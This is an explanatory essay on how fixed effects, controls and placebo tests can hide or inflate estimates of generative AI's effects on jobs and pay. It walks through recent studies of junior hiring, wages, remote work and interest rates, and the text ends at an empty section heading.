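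Suppose a firm has 500 jobs that are highly exposed to AI and 500 that are not. It adopts AI, then cuts the exposed jobs by 10% and the others by 4%, perhaps because a smaller firm needs fewer managers and receptionists. Employment at similar firms without AI doesn't change. AI has therefore eliminated 70 jobs, or 7% of the total.

Subtracting the firm's average fall of 7% leaves the exposed jobs 3 points below average and the others 3 points above, so the within-firm estimate of AI's effect is −6 points. That accounts for 30 of the 70 lost jobs, since 500 jobs were exposed. The estimate leaves out the 4% fall that both groups shared, which cost the other 40 jobs. A comparison with firms without AI could have shown that AI caused this shared fall, but each of those firms has its own fixed effect, so it contributes only the gap between its own exposed and other jobs, which is zero.

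The same estimate can also come from a firm where nobody lost a job:

| What the firm does after adopting AI | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | All jobs | Within-firm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts both groups | −10% | −4% | −7% | −6 points |
| Keeps exposed staff and hires others | 0% | +6% | +3% | −6 points |
| Hires in both groups | +4% | +10% | +7% | −6 points |

The last two rows could happen if AI made the firm productive enough to win more business. Reading −6 points as the number of jobs lost would understate the losses in the first row and suggest losses in the other two, where there were none.

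### Moving to a firm that pays less

Suppose an analyst loses a job at a firm that pays analysts $36 an hour and finds one at a firm that pays them $30. For full-time work, the loss is about $12,500 a year. Controlling for occupation and hours would not hide this loss, because neither has changed. Firm-by-year effects would hide it, because they limit the comparison to the new firm's other staff, who were already on its pay scale.

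If each firm started with 10 analysts, the move lowers average analyst pay across the two firms from $33.00 to $32.70, even though analyst pay within each firm has not changed. Losses of this kind made up much of the harm that Kogan and colleagues found from labour-saving technology.

Controlling for the firm where each person worked in 2022 avoids this problem, because the analyst still counts as part of the $36 firm. But if the control allows a separate change for each of these firms in each year, it removes any loss shared by everyone who worked there in 2022, such as the 4-point fall in the earlier example.

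A worker can lose in a similar way without changing firms. People often raise their pay by moving to a better-paying employer. If AI reduces vacancies at the $36 firm, an analyst who would have moved there from the $30 firm stays and earns $6 an hour less than they would have without AI. Neither firm has changed what it pays, so a comparison within firms shows no effect.

### Why researchers use these controls

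Jobs exposed to AI are concentrated in certain industries, and other things happened to those industries at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Suppose that 80 of every 100 jobs in software firms are exposed, compared with 20 of every 100 in hospitals, and that the two industries are the same size. Interest rates rise, and software firms, which depend more on borrowing and investors, cut every kind of job by 10%. Hospitals cut no jobs, and AI has no effect anywhere. Exposed jobs then fall by 8% and other jobs by 2%, so a simple comparison would wrongly attribute a 6-point loss to AI. Controlling for industry-by-year effects correctly gives an estimate of zero, because exposed and other jobs fell by the same percentage within software firms.

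Exposed occupations may differ from others in more than their exposure to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that rising interest rates, not AI, are the most plausible reason for the fall in young workers' employment in exposed US occupations. Brookings lists other possible differences, including exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

Employment trends differ enough between industries that the choice to include industry-by-year effects matters. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, employment in the most exposed tenth of US sectors has fallen by 1% since late 2022, while total employment has grown by about 2.5%. Employment in computer systems design fell by 5%. Industry-by-year effects remove all of these differences, so they correctly exclude any part caused by interest rates or the end of a hiring boom, but they also hide any part caused by AI.

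The controls also don't rule out every other explanation. If expensive borrowing leads software firms to cancel new products, the firms may lay off developers and keep their accountants. Developers are more exposed to AI than many of their colleagues, so the layoffs would look like an effect of AI even in a comparison of workers within the same firm.

### Pay for exposed jobs within the same firm

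*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares pay in more and less exposed jobs within the same industry, and then within the same firm. It uses two US datasets, both limited to six service sectors, including finance, information and professional services.

The first dataset, a yearly government survey of employers, covers 431 occupations in 37 industries from 2018 to 2025. It records the median hourly pay of everyone in each occupation and industry. The second comes from Revelio, a company that collects online résumés, professional profiles and job advertisements. It runs to June 2026 and divides workers into about 1.7 million job groups, each made up of one firm's staff in one occupation and one metropolitan area.

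In the survey data, each occupation's exposure score doesn't change over time. In the Revelio data, each job group's score depends on its mix of detailed specialities on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released. Without a fixed date, a firm that later got rid of its most exposed specialists would appear to have become less exposed.

In the survey data, fixed effects remove lasting differences between occupations within each industry, along with each industry's average change in each year. In the Revelio data, they remove lasting differences between job groups, along with the average change in each year for each firm and each metropolitan area. Azar and colleagues also control for how common remote work was in each occupation's job ads before ChatGPT.

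They express the results as the difference between a job at the 90th percentile of exposure and one at the 10th:

| Outcome | Data | Change for the more exposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, 2025 | Employer survey | −4.9% |
| Pay offered in job advertisements, by 2026 | Revelio | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new positions, 2026 | Revelio | −10.8% |
| Share of workers who moved straight to another job in a year | Revelio | −2.8 points |
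| Share who left and started no new job within 90 days | Revelio | No clear change |

In both datasets, pay in more and less exposed jobs moved together before 2022, so a long-running trend is unlikely to explain the results. Starting pay may have fallen more than median pay because firms can change pay more quickly for new staff than for existing staff. Revelio partly estimates starting pay from sources such as salary websites and visa applications, but advertised pay, which it takes directly from job advertisements, also fell.

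A relative fall of 4.9% could mean that exposed workers took a pay cut of that size, or that their pay stayed the same while pay in less exposed jobs in the same industry rose by 5%.

The employment evidence is too imprecise to establish Azar and colleagues' conclusion that AI has so far affected pay before headcount. They found no statistically detectable change in employment, but their estimate for the survey data works out to a fall of about 11% between the 10th and 90th percentiles, with a margin of error from a fall of about 28% to a rise of about 10%. That range includes a serious loss of jobs.

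### How firm is the pay result?

The result has the same sign in every check that Azar and colleagues report, but its size varies a lot. In the survey data, their main method gives more weight to jobs whose exposure is unusual for their industry, broad occupation and suitability for remote work, to make more and less exposed jobs comparable. This method gives an average fall of 4.6% for 2023 to 2025. Over the same gap in exposure, the fall is about 1.3% without the weights and nearly 7% with weights from a different formula. Most of the estimated fall in the survey data therefore depends on how one makes dissimilar occupations comparable.

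In the Revelio data, starting pay fell by an average of 5.8% from 2023 to 2026. Adding controls for the sex, race, education and experience of the people in each job group barely changes this estimate, so firms don't seem to be paying less simply because they now hire less experienced people. Unmeasured differences in ability could still contribute to the fall.

Azar and colleagues then added stricter fixed effects. Occupation-by-year effects remove anything that happened to an occupation across the whole country, such as a slump in demand for developers. Their strictest version also removes anything that happened to an occupation within one firm or one metropolitan area. The estimated fall grew to about 9% to 11% for the same gap in exposure.

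Extra fixed effects therefore don't always shrink an estimate. These larger estimates make a national slump in certain occupations an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure AI's total effect on pay any better. They compare staff in the same occupation whose specialities differ somewhat in exposure, so they leave out any loss that the whole occupation shared. Going from those small differences to the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is also a long extrapolation.

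By contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. Dominski and colleagues found a rise of about 2% or almost no change, depending on the design. Azar and colleagues look only at six office-heavy sectors and, in Revelio, mostly at new positions, so the studies don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the direction of AI's effect on pay in exposed occupations is not settled.

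### What the pay of a job leaves out

All of these figures measure the pay of jobs rather than of individual workers. Revelio's data contain individual careers, but Azar and colleagues average pay by job group before estimating the effect. Neither group's average would show the pay cut taken by the analyst who moved from the $36 firm to the $30 firm.

The fall in job-to-job moves could be hiding losses of this kind. Before ChatGPT, a little under 10% of workers moved straight to another job each year, so a fall of 2.8 points means nearly three in ten of those moves did not happen. If each missed move would have raised pay by $6 an hour, average pay after one year would be about 17 cents an hour lower than without AI, and the gap would grow as more people missed a move. This loss would not appear as a lower wage for any particular job.

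Some of the missing moves may have been unwelcome, since the figure includes people who were laid off and quickly found another job. However, Azar and colleagues also find that workers have become less likely to leave over pay. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, 1% higher advertised pay went with about 5% fewer departures before ChatGPT and about 3% fewer since. This suggests exposed workers have fewer good alternatives, which lets employers pay them less without losing them. The response also weakened in the least exposed fifth, from about 1.9% to 1.4%, so AI may not be the whole reason.

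Firm-by-year effects also remove pay cuts across a whole firm. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, instead compared exposed firms with unexposed ones. Average pay at exposed firms fell by 4.5% relative to the others, and starting pay for junior staff fell by 6.3%. Adding these figures to the within-firm results would double-count the lower pay of exposed jobs inside each firm, which the firm comparison already includes. The comparison also includes anything else that happened to exposed firms, such as the contraction of the technology sector.

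### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Within firms, pay losses were largest in junior positions. By 2026, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with a fall in starting pay of about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no clear change for senior ones. Pay also fell in junior positions held by people over 40, so rank seems to matter, not just age.

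*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) looks at employment instead, and studies firms that use AI rather than firms whose jobs are exposed to it. It also uses Revelio's data, covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to early 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised at least once for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 3.7% of firms qualified, but they were large and had about 16% of the jobs.

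The first comparison has no firm-by-quarter effects. From early 2023, the number of junior employees at adopting firms fell relative to other firms, by about 9% after six quarters. The second comparison adds firm-by-quarter effects, so it measures whether the gap between junior and senior staff within a firm widened more at adopters. It also removes changes that affected junior and senior staff differently across a whole sector. The estimate is again about 9%.

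In the invented firm that cut exposed jobs by 10% and others by 4%, the same two comparisons would give −10 and −6. They agree here because senior employment at adopting firms continued its earlier upward trend, so the firm effects had no shared loss to remove. Making both comparisons is the most useful way to check for hidden losses, and it takes only one extra regression.

Most of the decline in junior employment came from reduced hiring. After 2022, adopters hired 4.0 fewer junior workers per quarter than expected from the comparison with other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% reduction, but they divide by the average across all firms, which is about 5 junior hires per quarter. Adopters are much larger, and the paper's figures imply that they hire about 15. The reduction is therefore closer to 25%, which is more consistent with a 9% fall in junior employment. Departures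 of junior staff also fell, which offset part of the drop in hiring.

The timing is harder to explain. Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release and before most of these firms had advertised their first AI role. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over. But when they line firms up by the date of that first advertisement, junior employment holds steady beforehand and starts to fall about two quarters afterwards. If firms had cut hiring in anticipation, some of the decline should have come before the advertisement.

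They also tested whether adopters are simply more sensitive to interest rates. Between 2015 and 2021, adopters did not cut jobs more than other firms after unexpected rate rises. This is only partly reassuring, because rates rose much faster in 2022 and 2023 than at any time in that period.

Neither comparison can show what happened to the young people whom adopters didn't hire, because those people never appear in the firms' records. They may have found a similar job elsewhere, a worse one or none.

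### Comparing whole industries

In the US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) keeps the differences between industries that industry-by-year effects would remove. Tucker uses administrative records that link workers to employers, groups them by industry and state, and compares the most AI-exposed fifth of these groups with the rest.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed groups fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. As at the adopting firms, the main cause was a sudden drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it divides hires by the size of the workforce, which had shrunk. An employer that hired 20 young people a year with a staff of 100 needs to hire fewer than 18 to keep the same rate with a staff of 88. Earnings growth for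 young workers in the most exposed industries also slowed slightly.

Because the comparison keeps differences between industries, it is more open to the interest-rate objection. Tucker estimates that monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 of the 12 points. Exposed industries were not especially sensitive to rate changes on average, and rates did not explain how suddenly hiring fell. But some of the trends shifted around the start of the pandemic, so AI may not account for all of the rest of the decline either. Industry-by-year effects would have avoided the objection by removing most of the differences under dispute.

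Studies that include industry-by-year effects can still find differences linked to AI exposure. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) compared the same industries in different states, using records that cover nearly all US employers. When exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was 7% higher. Employment was 4% higher where AI probably needs people to work with it, and no different where AI can do the task alone.

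These results and Tucker's can both be right. Suppose AI cuts an industry's employment by 10% in Texas, where its workforce is slightly less exposed, and by 8% in Oklahoma, where it is slightly more exposed and more productive as a result. Industry-by-year effects remove the national fall of about 9% and leave a 2-point advantage for Oklahoma. The study would find that exposure is associated with more jobs, although the industry has shrunk in both states. Tucker also looks only at the youngest workers, who may be doing worse while total employment grows. Johnston and Makridis find the gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. They attribute this to business AI tools that were already on sale, but something else may have favoured those states and industries.

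*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, also compares the same industries across states, but measures AI use by how often workers say they use it. Output was higher where workers used AI more, while the differences in employment were too imprecise to interpret. The output pattern does not appear when the comparison is between industries alone. The AI use data are from 2025 and 2026, but the output data are from 2016 to 2024, so places that were already doing well may have taken up AI sooner.

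### When AI also changes the comparison group

All of these estimates are differences between two groups, and AI can affect both. Many of the people it displaces will take jobs in the group that the researcher treats as unaffected.

Suppose there are 100 exposed jobs and 100 other jobs. AI eliminates 10 of the exposed jobs, and all 10 people find work in the other group. Exposed employment falls by 10% and other employment rises by 10%, so the estimated effect is −20 percentage points, although total employment has not changed. The estimate exaggerates the loss of jobs because it counts each mover twice.

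Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs can instead hide a fall in pay. If exposed jobs pay $30 an hour and the others pay $20, each person who moves from the first group to the second loses $10 an hour. If competition from these newcomers also pushes pay in the other jobs down to $19, the workers already there lose 5%. If pay in the exposed jobs also falls by 5%, to $28.50, the comparison shows no effect on pay, even though everyone is worse off.

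The size of this problem depends on how large the comparison group is and how easily people move into it. Adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data have roughly one junior employee for every seven at other firms. If every young person whom adopters turned away had joined one of those other firms, junior employment at those firms would have risen by only about 1%, and the true fall at adopters would be about 8% instead of 9%. Studies that compare occupations are more vulnerable, because exposed occupations employ a large part of the workforce. In Azar and colleagues' survey data, most employment is in jobs with middling exposure, so there is no large unaffected baseline group.

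Carpena and Galle (2024), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, built a model in which the size of a new technology's distributional effects depends on how easily people can move between occupations. If they can move easily, they leave an occupation as its pay starts to fall, which spreads the loss across other occupations and makes the pay gap that researchers measure smaller and harder to detect than if they couldn't move. A small relative effect on pay could therefore mean that AI did little or that many people shared the loss.

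AI can also bring people into exposed occupations by making them easier to enter, as Hosseini and Lichtinger argue in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (2026). Pay could then rise in the occupations those people leave, since fewer workers remain. If it does, a relative fall in pay in exposed occupations would partly reflect that rise and overstate what exposed workers had lost.

No comparison between groups can detect an effect that is the same for everyone. If AI lowered all pay by 2%, or raised it by 2% through cheaper services, the relative pay of more and less exposed workers would not change. Johnston and Makridis, writing in ProMarket, an online publication based at the University of Chicago, similarly object that Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study leaves out effects on a whole region or sector because it compares chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation.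 If software engineers become more productive, for example, firms may move to the area and also hire more people in less exposed jobs.

Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because the fixed effects absorb the part of the change that is common to all groups. Hosseini and Lichtinger list it among their study's limits, and Azar and colleagues also say that they can't measure changes common to all occupations. Estimating a total effect from a relative one requires an assumption about what happened to the comparison group. For the firm with 1,000 jobs, a researcher who assumes that AI didn't affect the less exposed half would conclude that it eliminated 30 jobs, while one who knows that AI reduced jobs in that half by 4% would conclude that it eliminated 70.

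## What if a control is both a rival explanation and a channel?

Even a control measured before generative AI spread can hide an effect if it closely tracks which occupations AI affects most. The clearest case is the share of graduates in an occupation. Graduate jobs involve a lot of documented knowledge, which AI handles well, but the pandemic and other events also affected graduates in particular. In US payroll data, controlling for the graduate share halves the shortfall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether AI caused the half that disappears. The disputes over remote work and interest rates face a similar problem.

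### The payroll estimates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divide occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

They measure the 19% shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs against employment growth in less exposed jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would now have about 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have about 89, which is 19% fewer. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

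To add controls, they calculate the percentage change in young people's employment in each occupation, then use a regression to compare the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth. Their main version includes only firms present since January 2018, to check pre-pandemic trends. The table gives the gap in percentage points for each set of controls, with 95% ranges based on the reported standard errors.

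| Controls, measured by occupation | Gap, firms present since 2018 | 95% range | Gap, firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 | −17.4 |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3 | −25.1 to −9.5 | −17.1 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 | −5.9 |
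| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and graduates together | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 | −5.1 |

Of the controls, only the share of graduates changes the estimate much. It also widens the margin of error, because exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, so few occupations are high on one measure but low on the other. With that control, the range runs from a slight gain to a loss larger than the estimate without controls.

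The results are similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues include part-time and temporary workers, or firms that opened or closed during the period. That eases the earlier concern about whom their sample leaves out.

### What the graduate share stands for

The graduate shares come from a 2017 government survey, so they were measured early enough to serve as a baseline control. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe education as a possible channel for AI's effects. Generative AI is best at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is largely what formal schooling provides. The share of graduates in an occupation may therefore measure how much of its work AI can do, perhaps better in some cases than the exposure score does. If so, controlling for that share would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

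The graduate share could also reflect something unrelated to AI. For example, school and university closures may have left recent graduates less prepared for work, which would reduce hiring in graduate jobs with or without AI. In that case the control removes a confounder, and the smaller estimate is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the two estimates, about −18 and −9 points, are the ends of a range.

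This holds only under further assumptions. Suppose there are 100 occupations of equal size. Of the 50 highly exposed ones, 40 employ mostly graduates. Of the 50 others, 10 do. Young people's employment falls by 20% in exposed graduate occupations, by 10% in occupations that are only exposed or only graduate, and not at all in the rest. The average fall is 18% in exposed occupations and 2% in the others, so the estimate without a control is −16 points. The estimate that holds the graduate share fixed is −10. At least four explanations fit these figures:

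| What happened | AI's true effect on the gap | Estimate without control | Estimate with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cut exposed jobs by 10% and the pandemic cut graduate jobs by 10% | −10 | −16 | −10 |
| AI caused every fall, and the exposure score missed some of what AI can do in graduate jobs | −16 | −16 | −10 |
| The same, but graduate jobs would have grown by 5% without AI | −19 | −16 | −10 |
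| Remote work cut exposed jobs by 10%, the pandemic cut graduate jobs by 10%, and AI did nothing | 0 | −16 | −10 |

The range contains the true effect in only the first two rows. It is therefore valid only if any independent change in graduate jobs was harmful and no other factor omitted from the regression affected exposed jobs.

The controlled estimate also relies on extrapolation. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so none can be compared directly with an exposed occupation such as software development. The regression instead assumes that a higher graduate share changes employment by the same amount at every level of exposure.

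Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on that assumption. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment declined overall, with only small differences by exposure. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment grew overall but fell in the most exposed jobs, and this difference appeared among workers up to age 30. A setback that hit only graduates cannot easily explain the second pattern. The first could reflect either a setback for all graduates or an effect of AI across graduate work, with exposure scores too crude to show which jobs were affected most.

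They also scored each job title by how much it depends on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks or written procedures. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high scores, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they held the graduate share fixed. The mechanism they propose for AI's effect is therefore hard to separate from education.

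A more useful test looks for patterns that the rival explanations don't predict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to measure how much people in each occupation use AI to automate tasks or to help them work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of automation, and by less at older ages. Using AI for help had no clear relationship with young people's employment. Interest rates or pandemic schooling would not obviously produce that difference. However, the usage data start in 2025, so some employers may have automated tasks because they had already stopped hiring juniors.

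### How the headline figure changed

The 19% figure is the study's third headline estimate. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) led with a 13% relative decline, based on data up to July. In November, Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the figure to 16%. Both estimates came from regressions with firm-by-month effects. The August 2026 version leads with the raw divergence, on the grounds that it requires no modelling choices. By that measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points over the following year, not the 6 points suggested by comparing 19% with 13%.

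The firm-adjusted estimate has become weaker for the most exposed jobs. In an appendix to the August 2026 version, the estimated decline is about 7% through June 2026. Under the first version's stricter sample rules, it is about 5% and not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with about 11% in 2025. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth held steady at about 10% to 12%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the change to better methods for matching job titles to exposure scores and filling in missing occupations.

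The 13%, 16% and 19% figures do not all use the same measure, though a reader who saw only the numbers would think that one measure had risen steadily. The raw figure usefully includes whole-firm cuts that AI may have caused, which the earlier figures left out. But it also includes cuts with other causes, such as the end of the technology hiring boom.

The raw figure is also larger in the payroll records than in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the payroll records. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, it fell by only 2.2 points, with a range from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at −23.1 and −21.3. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the payroll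 gap was −7.4 and the survey gap was +24.5. Changes to the survey's population weights account for some of the difference, but applying the 19% to the whole country would be unsafe.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that studies of AI have mistaken the effect of remote work for that of AI. They reason that remote work makes juniors less attractive to hire, because juniors need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder at a distance. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measure an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. The rank correlation between this measure and AI exposure is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both rank occupations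 identically.

AI exposure and remote-work exposure each seem to matter when entered alone. After 2022, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.34 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure and by 1.69 points for each standard deviation of remote-work exposure. When both are entered together, the AI estimate shrinks to −0.41, while the remote-work estimate shrinks only to −1.42. Estimates that compare broad occupations across firms follow the same pattern.

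If the AI score is noisy, the remote-work measure could pick up AI's effect and produce this result. In Lambert and Schindler's simulations of that case for new hires, the AI score needed to contain about as much noise as signal before it regularly gave misleading results. They also found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations, by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

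Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on the payroll data and got the opposite result. With AI exposure and remote work entered separately, the junior share of hires had fallen by 2025 by 1.06 points for each standard deviation of AI exposure and by 0.32 for remote work. With both in the regression, the AI estimate strengthened to −1.52 and the remote-work estimate turned positive, at +0.59. The equation is the same, so the difference comes from the data. One possible reason is that the payroll study defines junior by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler define it by the seniority of the position. If firms now fill junior posts with people in their thirties, the payroll measure would fall and Lambert and Schindler's would not.

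In the payroll version, the estimate for AI exposure alone shifted by 0.43 points between 2018 and 2019, before either generative AI or mass remote work. It was already −0.48 in 2022, and nearly all of that year came before ChatGPT. Because the estimate moved this much without AI, it is hard to attribute the whole 1.06-point fall by 2025 to AI.

In the US household survey, Dominski and colleagues found that the fall in young workers was unchanged when they controlled for how much of an occupation's work people can do from home. At least half of the fall remained under each of their other remote-work controls. Remote work may therefore explain part of the decline, but only Lambert and Schindler's data suggest that it explains most.

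Remote work may also be part of how AI affects jobs. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If AI replaces junior staff mainly where remote work had already turned their work into written instructions and digital files, the measure of remote work would predict the job losses better than AI exposure does, even though AI caused them. Remote work would also be partly responsible because it made the losses possible, and a regression that includes both measures side by side can't separate their contributions. Lambert and Schindler do not claim to rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

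### Interest rates

The case for interest rates rests largely on timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, report that US job adverts in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products. They add that nearly half of the decline in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had released the tools for building ChatGPT into other software only in March 2023, and did not release its version for large companies until August. Adverts for exposed jobs also fell more than other adverts in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

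They also show why a general hiring slowdown can look like an effect on the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Experienced workers are therefore a weaker comparison group than they seem, since a slowdown unrelated to AI would also shrink the youngest group and leave the older groups unchanged.

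Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others. In the table above, controlling for that sensitivity changes the estimate by only a tenth of a point. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries such as construction. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. If the measure misses how the 2022 rate rises affected those industries, controlling for it would barely change the estimate even if interest rates explained much of the decline.

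The later data support Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, although interest rates had stabilised and then fallen. They also found a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and other occupations hire people at more similar ages, so the ageing effect is less likely to explain the whole gap.

Different causes plausibly dominated at different times. According to the February 2026 note, the firm-adjusted decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and earlier declines probably had other causes, at least in part. A ProMarket article on Swedish job adverts supports this for the early period. It reports little evidence that ChatGPT had an effect, and Sweden's central bank had begun raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared.

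### Decline before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, examined people who claimed unemployment insurance between January 2015 and October 2025. They divided the number of claimants in each state and broad occupation group by the number of people working in it, which approximates the risk of being on benefits. That risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap widened during the pandemic, when many office workers could work from home. It began to narrow sharply in early 2022 and was gone in some quarters of 2023 to 2025.

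Frank and colleagues then tested whether exposure predicted a rise in risk after ChatGPT's release. It was a strong predictor when they ignored interest rates. When they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, the extra rise after ChatGPT was no longer significant and explained almost none of the variation in risk.

This control has the opposite problem from the earlier interest-rate measure. The single national interest rate climbed steeply in the months around ChatGPT's release and then stayed high, so controlling for it could remove an AI effect as easily as an interest-rate effect. The rise in risk before November 2022 is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the regression.

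Benefit claims also miss people who have never had a job, the group at the centre of the dispute, because they usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues add that claims miss workers who moved to lower-paid jobs without claiming benefits in between. They therefore also examined 10.6 million online career profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gaps opened months or even a year before ChatGPT's launch.

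In the same data, graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that language models have took less time to find a job after ChatGPT's release, and those who entered highly exposed occupations had higher starting pay. These results count against the view that AI has devalued what graduates learn. But the pay figures are Revelio's estimates, and the data omit anyone who found no job within three years.

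Frank and colleagues caution against treating November 2022 as a clean start date. Language models were improving before then and have improved faster since, and employers may act on what they expect AI to do. The early decline is therefore evidence against AI as the cause of the 2022 downturn, but it does not limit how large AI's effects could be in 2025 or 2026.

### What a placebo test can reveal

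A placebo test repeats the same comparison for a period when the supposed cause could not have operated. If an effect still appears, something else is producing it.

*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses an annual US employer survey to relate employment growth in 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025 to a score based on how much of each occupation's work people already do with AI. The main regression controls for each occupation's median wage in 2022 and includes a separate intercept for each broad occupation group, such as office work or healthcare. Employment grew about 0.7% less for each standard deviation increase in the score (coefficient −0.007, range −0.022 to +0.008).

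Without the intercepts, the coefficient is −0.027 and clearly different from zero. The same regression gives −0.016 for May 2016 to May 2019, before generative AI was used at work. More than half of the apparent effect therefore looks like an old trend. The control may be removing that trend rather than hiding an effect of AI that works by shrinking whole groups such as office jobs.

The placebo is imprecise too, with a range from −0.035 to +0.003, so the size of the old trend is uncertain. It is also informative to run the placebo on the regression with the intercepts, which gives +0.010 for 2016 to 2019. Subtracting the earlier period from the later one then gives the following:

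| Regression | 2022–2025 | 2016–2019 | Change between the periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without intercepts for broad occupation groups | −0.027 | −0.016 | −0.011 |
| With the intercepts | −0.007 | +0.010 | −0.017 |

The two regressions produced very different estimates for 2022–2025 but similar estimates of how much the pattern changed. If the estimates for the two periods are independent, both changes have a margin of error of about 0.025, so neither is distinguishable from zero. The subtraction also assumes that the old trend would have continued through the pandemic and the rate rises, which nobody can check.

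Brynjolfsson and colleagues face a different kind of earlier trend, one that changed direction. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, compared with the least exposed, rose about 13 points from its 2018 and 2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. They attribute 13 points of the fall to the end of the pandemic boom. They argue that a return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, when the gap reached its old level, but it fell another 17 points. The boom is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, though this does not rule out a separate cause that began later.

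Past recessions provide another placebo test. In a companion paper, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Meng and Chen compare young workers in exposed and other jobs, then subtract the same comparison for older workers. In the US household survey, young people's relative employment has recently fallen by about 12% (0.127 on a log scale), although the number of young people in exposed jobs has barely changed. Similar relative declines followed the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, so an ordinary recession can produce a gap of this kind. But in those earlier episodes employment in exposed jobs also fell for older workers, which has not clearly happened this time.

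### How much job loss a null result allows

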